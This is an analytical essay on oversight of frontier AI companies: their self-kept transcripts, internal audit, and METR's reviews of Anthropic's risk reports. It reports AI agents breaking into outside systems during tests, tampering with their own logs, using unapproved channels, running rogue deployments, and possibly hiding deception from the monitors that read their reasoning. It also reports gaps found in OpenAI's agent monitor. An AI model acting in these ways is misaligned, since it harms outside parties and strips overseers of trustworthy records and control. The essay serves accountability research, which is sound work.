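*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes a different failure. Anthropic had set up filters to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data. Because of a wrong setting, the filters didn't remove those transcripts for several generations of models. Nobody noticed until odd behaviour by a recent model led staff to the problem.

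Anthropic has added controls that would very likely have prevented the deletion. Its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters, and an automated monitor reads only 0.2% of requests in one large category of internal traffic. The models' recent cybersecurity incidents all occurred in this category, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. If the monitor picked requests at random, it would have an 18% chance of reading at least one request from an incident spread over 100 requests.

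### Searching old transcripts

A company that keeps transcripts it hasn't read can search them later, but it needs a reason to do so. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) describe an example in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. It discovered break-ins at three outside companies. Anthropic's models had carried them out some months before, when a contractor's mistake gave a test environment internet access, and nobody had noticed at the time.

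The first review covered 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered whether the three incidents were the only ones. A later search of 481 million transcripts found four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company also found other misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, though without breaking into outside systems.

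Anthropic also judged how serious its own incidents were. It called the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models did nothing unrelated to their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic published the transcript of one incident, so outsiders can check its judgement of that one.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its models on real websites. One model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. Anthropic apparently recognised that its model had written the tip before the police did. The police had their own record of the tip from when the model sent it, but that record was of little use for detecting the problem without a reason to suspect that an AI wrote it.

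### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI lists them in its technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise how significant this was |
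| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI's responders to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of an internal system | OpenAI shut the system down and made repairs, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
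| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to evidence of its agents' involvement | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't learn its agents were responsible until about a week after the break-in.

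The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys that its agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

The filter lapse wasn't visible in Anthropic's log, but OpenAI's monitoring did produce warnings. Staff either didn't pass them on or didn't think them serious enough to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, uses "should have" instead of "could have".

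OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This probably overstates what monitoring would have achieved in July, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the attack by studying the behaviour involved. The alert would also have had to reach someone willing to stop the test.

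The agents also tried to alter the logs of their own actions, according to two outside research groups that Forlini quotes. Tamper-evident logs could help expose such changes, provided the agents can't control what the system writes to them.

### What the companies chose to tell

Some readers take these disclosures as a sign that internal records work. Assuming that Anthropic hadn't left out the worst, thezvi found the company's report moderately reassuring. Anthropic disclosed embarrassing failures that outsiders had almost no way to discover, whereas companies that reported their own violations to the EPA mostly reported paperwork errors. OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence of candour, because Hugging Face was already investigating and had a clue that pointed to OpenAI.

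Freedman and Hadfield, who want licensed outside verifiers, argue that the public knows about the incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That seems true of the filter lapse and the deleted jobs, but not quite of the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face announced before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

Both companies also left out information. Anthropic asked one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to review a draft of the August report against internal documents. Claude objected that Anthropic had redacted the whole account of an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the instructions it gave the agents. California's investigators have alleged that OpenAI is withholding details of other incidents.

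Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows some redactions in Risk Reports and describes outside review of the reports as an aim. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand such a review but had not done so when the August report came out. METR, an outside evaluator, later reviewed that report.

Self-kept records are most clearly useful after somebody has noticed a problem. Stored transcripts let Anthropic examine eleven months of unfiltered traffic, which no visiting auditor could have done from a sample. The records were much less useful for detecting problems in the first place. The first sign often came from an outsider, from damage, or from another company's announcement. Because these cases include only known failures, they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

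### Internal audit that reports to the board

Companies could look for such failures before anything goes wrong, without giving outsiders full access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a permanent team that checks the company's safeguards and reports directly to its board. Such teams are standard at listed companies and banks. Reporting to the board matters because managers who receive an audit of their own work can delay or soften it.

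Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels:

| Level | What the team would check | A failure it might have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether safety tests are valid and filters block what they should | A filter that misses dangerous requests |
| System | Whether logging, monitoring and access rules work in daily use | Anthropic's unfiltered vendor traffic and unmonitored agents |
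| Governance | Who can approve a release, stop a test or take a concern to senior staff | OpenAI's unheeded warnings in May and June |

The examples in the right-hand column aren't from their paper, which appeared before Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed these failures. An auditor working at the system level might list every route to a model and ask for the filter's log for each. The vendors' route would have stood out because its log was empty.

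Gomez and colleagues expect audits of models to go out of date fastest, because new ways to get around safeguards keep appearing. Audits of systems and governance stay current longer and cost less. But an annual audit could still miss a lot, since Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart. More frequent audits would take more of the safety teams' time.

Companies also have to decide who does the auditing. An outside firm is more independent than employees, but giving it access increases the security risk. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists and limit what each can see.

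The paper proposes such a team but doesn't test one, so it can't show how many gaps the team would find. The best hint comes from the ACFE's survey of workplace fraud, in which internal auditors uncovered far more cases than external auditors did. That result may not carry over to AI companies, because a payment is easier to check than a safety evaluation.

A board can also ignore its auditors or keep their findings secret. OpenAI (2026) says its board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review that followed the Hugging Face attack, but the harm had already occurred. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies must make someone responsible for assuring the board that their management of systemic risk is adequate. Each company chooses who does this, and the assurance goes to the board rather than to the public.

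## Outside reviewers inside AI companies

An outside reviewer, unlike an internal audit team, can publish its findings, but their value depends on what the company lets the reviewer see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed non-public evidence at AI companies several times since August 2025, mostly at Anthropic.

### The 2025 pilot

In summer 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage. The report covered the risk that a model might act on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by spoiling safety research or hiding flaws in code. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in detail how METR checked the argument.

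The review ran from 20 August to 28 October. Anthropic gave METR the complete report, the version with planned redactions, a draft critique by an Anthropic team, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 was below one of the company's danger thresholds. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, as it had asked OpenAI to do for GPT-5.

One assumption concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which staff and automated monitors read for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for writing about deception, the model may learn to leave deception out of its reasoning while still deceiving people.

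Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside the company. The people who wrote the report had apparently believed the first answer, and might have gone on believing it if METR had not asked for details.

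METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. By the time it published, it had interviewed one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. This is little reassurance, because if one employee in ten had known that an answer was false and been willing to say so, interviewing one employee at random would have had a 10% chance of revealing it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that a model could behave badly by something like instinct, without any written reasoning for a monitor to catch. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report by then.

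Anthropic's argument rested partly on not having found any worrying incidents. METR recommended that the company put more effort into gathering and documenting them, because the lack of known incidents is reassuring only if someone has looked for them. METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It said afterwards that it had to assume good faith on many claims, and that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

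### Right conclusion, weak argument

METR (2026) also reviewed a sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March and explained the differences, so readers could see how its assessment changed as Anthropic revised the text.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the evidence did not adequately support this claim.

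Much of the trouble came from a staff survey about how employees used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and badly framed questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

Suppose a company asks ten employees whether a model could do their job. Nine say no and one doesn't reply, but the company reports ten noes. The report is wrong, but the error barely changes the statistics. Even ten real noes from a random sample could occur if about a quarter of all staff thought the model could do their job. The small sample is the more serious weakness, although the miscount is a reason to check the company's other figures.

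METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

METR accepted the conclusions of both the 2025 report and this section, so a pass/fail certificate would have looked the same for each. Only the written review showed that Anthropic's argument was much weaker the second time.

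### Just under two

A review that METR published in November 2026 centered on a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the definition from the framework's July 2026 version. Anthropic crosses the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the acceleration.

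A reader would therefore care whether AI had sped up the research by more or less than a factor of two. In its public August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors as Anthropic's belief that the work wasn't yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

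Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its report. Its central estimate of the speed-up there was just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

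The public sentence was true if the central estimate was right, since 1.97 is less than two. But it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic felt about it. METR noticed these omissions because it had both versions, and nobody could have found them by comparing Anthropic's public documents with each other.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

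Anthropic then changed its position. Cotra notes that in early November the company told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it told them it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Either basis is sufficient under the framework.

### Eleven weeks with internal data

METR wrote that review as part of a much deeper investigation of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of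 its models, mostly for analysing the data.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times, and its team was not unanimous.

The internal data mattered for this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. The scores of unreleased models, some of which an outsider wouldn't have known existed, make that much harder to believe.

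METR's access still had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the public has no finding on how that computing power was divided.

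### Findings without the evidence

Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from what METR published. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers.

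METR's terms varied considerably between reviews:

| Review of Anthropic | Non-public evidence | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, October 2025 | Full report, internal critique, test data, written answers, one staff interview | Review before publication, under a confidentiality agreement | Nothing |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report only | Could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback |
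| Speed of research, November 2026 | Internal data, private Risk Report, about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence |

The October 2026 terms come from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which describes the review as relatively lightweight. Of these three reviews, Anthropic removed evidence only from the one in which METR had seen the most. One would expect this if deep access mainly reveals trade secrets, but it also makes the most valuable review the hardest to check.

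Readers can check some of METR's reasoning. Its main analysis of test scores gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, and other reasonable analyses of the same scores give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure was 1.4. Someone who had only these numbers could reasonably doubt that the pace had doubled. METR's confidence in the doubling rests partly on evidence it can't show, as does its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

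Anthropic has accepted the criticism but has not changed the redactions. According to Brinsa, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that the redactions made the work harder to check. White (2026), the head of Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, told a British House of Commons committee on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR but would not hand over the unredacted report.

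The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's request exposes a weakness in Anthropic's explanation. Publishing the evidence might help a rival, but showing it in confidence to a parliamentary committee or a second evaluator would do so only if someone leaked it. A second evaluator could then check METR's judgement, roughly as the backchecks in Gujarat checked auditors' readings.

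### Reviews across several companies

METR has also worked with Anthropic's competitors. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they used internally. The study covered the month from 16 February. METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives the main finding that AI models at all four companies could start "minimal rogue deployments", in which agents run without their company's permission.

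Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent three weeks looking for ways around the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified the fixes.

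### Where the reviews fall on the audit scale

Brundage and colleagues call their four proposed levels of audit AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | How the audit works | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually takes weeks; auditors see some non-public information and largely accept what the company tells them | Problems visible in the material the company shows them |
| AAL-2 | Takes months; auditors interview staff and re-run some of the company's tests | Also differences between documents and practice, in the areas they examine |
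| AAL-3 | Auditors no longer assume that the company is honest | Deliberate deception as well as error |
| AAL-4 | Auditors verify claims continuously, with methods designed to withstand deception | Deception, with the highest confidence of the four levels |

METR's reviews don't fit the scale neatly because each examined a single argument or question rather than a company's overall safety practice. The October 2025 pilot was close to AAL-1. It lasted ten weeks and included an interview, but METR accepted most of Anthropic's answers without verifying them. The October 2026 review was lighter because it relied on a single document.

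The November 2026 assessment came closest to AAL-2 because it took months and included interviews and METR's own analysis of internal data. But METR didn't test the unreleased models, whereas Brundage and colleagues would let auditors switch a model's filters on and off even at AAL-1. The exercise at OpenAI was short and covered one system, but METR and Redwood did test the safeguard by trying to break it. None of this work reached AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues had considered not yet feasible.

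### Designing a compliance review

Most of these reviews also differed from compliance audits in what they assessed. METR mainly judged whether Anthropic was right about a risk, not whether the company had followed its framework. METR's finding about the early warning threshold came closest to a compliance finding.

In a paper for the research organisation GovAI, Homewood and colleagues set out six choices in designing a compliance review: who does it, what evidence they see, how they judge compliance, what they disclose, how their findings affect the company's decisions, and when the review takes place. For each choice they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option. A company could therefore commission a comprehensive review of its evidence and disclose only a minimal summary, or the reverse.

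Judged by these choices, the November work at Anthropic was strong on evidence and weaker on timing and consequences. METR published its opinion of the July models 113 days after the date the opinion applied to. Gomez and colleagues put major model releases roughly 110 days apart, so a company could have moved on to its next model by the time such a review appeared. METR also had no power to delay a model and could only publish its disagreement.

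The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies under review, sees a narrower role for outsiders. It treats third-party assessment mainly as a supplement to a developer's own tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Such an assessor might confirm that a filter blocks most requests for help with weapons, but would have no reason to ask whether the company had skipped a step in its framework. The Forum's concern about security is reasonable, but its approach leaves outsiders relying on the company's own records for evidence of its conduct.

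### Unpaid and still dependent

METR is not paid, which removes the problem that ruined the audits in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their auditors. But METR still needs access to the companies, and it acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. In the simple model of an auditor's reputation, the temptation to be lenient then comes from wanting another invitation rather than another fee.

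The right to veto a review can also hide the review's existence. If Anthropic had vetoed the October 2026 review, the public might never have learned of it. Under such terms, published reviews could be a favourable selection even if the reviewers are honest and the company has never used its veto. METR's right to disclose redactions in November was a clear improvement.

Personal ties can also affect reviewers' independence. One member of METR's November team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR couldn't meet the independence rules for accountants and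 has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

METR told the public in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November it drew attention to the redactions and the threshold, so Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic at all. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because each of these reviews depended on Anthropic's consent.

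Anthropic has since widened METR's access. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". It also wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team of six has desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

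There may not be enough people to do similar assessments at other companies. METR's November assessment took about 27 person-weeks to address essentially one question at one company. Repeating it at all six companies in the White House accord would take one person more than three years. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early talks with Hugging Face, but evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of specialists, as METR's job offer showed.

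### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

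The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public facts don't show who is right. The accounts may overlap, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule while telling a reviewer something the reviewer needed to know. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. A company could reduce that fear by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, on what staff may tell the reviewer and promising not to punish them for it.

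### Mistakes and concealment

METR's three clearest discoveries at Anthropic have something in common:

| What Anthropic first stated | What METR's review brought out | How Anthropic could have hidden it |
|---|---|---|
| Training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning | The pressure may not have been negligible | By repeating its first answer |
| A count of negative answers in a staff survey | One of them was a missing answer | By filling in the missing answer before METR saw it |
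| Research was not yet twice as fast | Anthropic privately thought it plausible that it was | By using the public wording in the private version too |

In each case, Anthropic supplied the information that exposed the problem. The discoveries are good evidence that an outsider can find reasoning errors and misleading summaries when a company cooperates. METR had few means of detecting false or missing records, so the discoveries provide almost no evidence about them.

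A reviewer also misses problems outside the agreed subject of the review. METR carried out its 2025 pilot while Anthropic's biological weapons filter was off for outside vendors. METR had no particular reason to notice, because the sabotage report didn't cover biological weapons.

To look for concealment, METR would need to choose more of its own evidence. For instance, it could pick interviewees at random from a staff list or compare Anthropic's account of its training runs with a cloud provider's records. Employee-like access might also help, because six reviewers with desks in the building could find problems by chance, as employees do, if their access extends beyond the files that Anthropic expects them to read.
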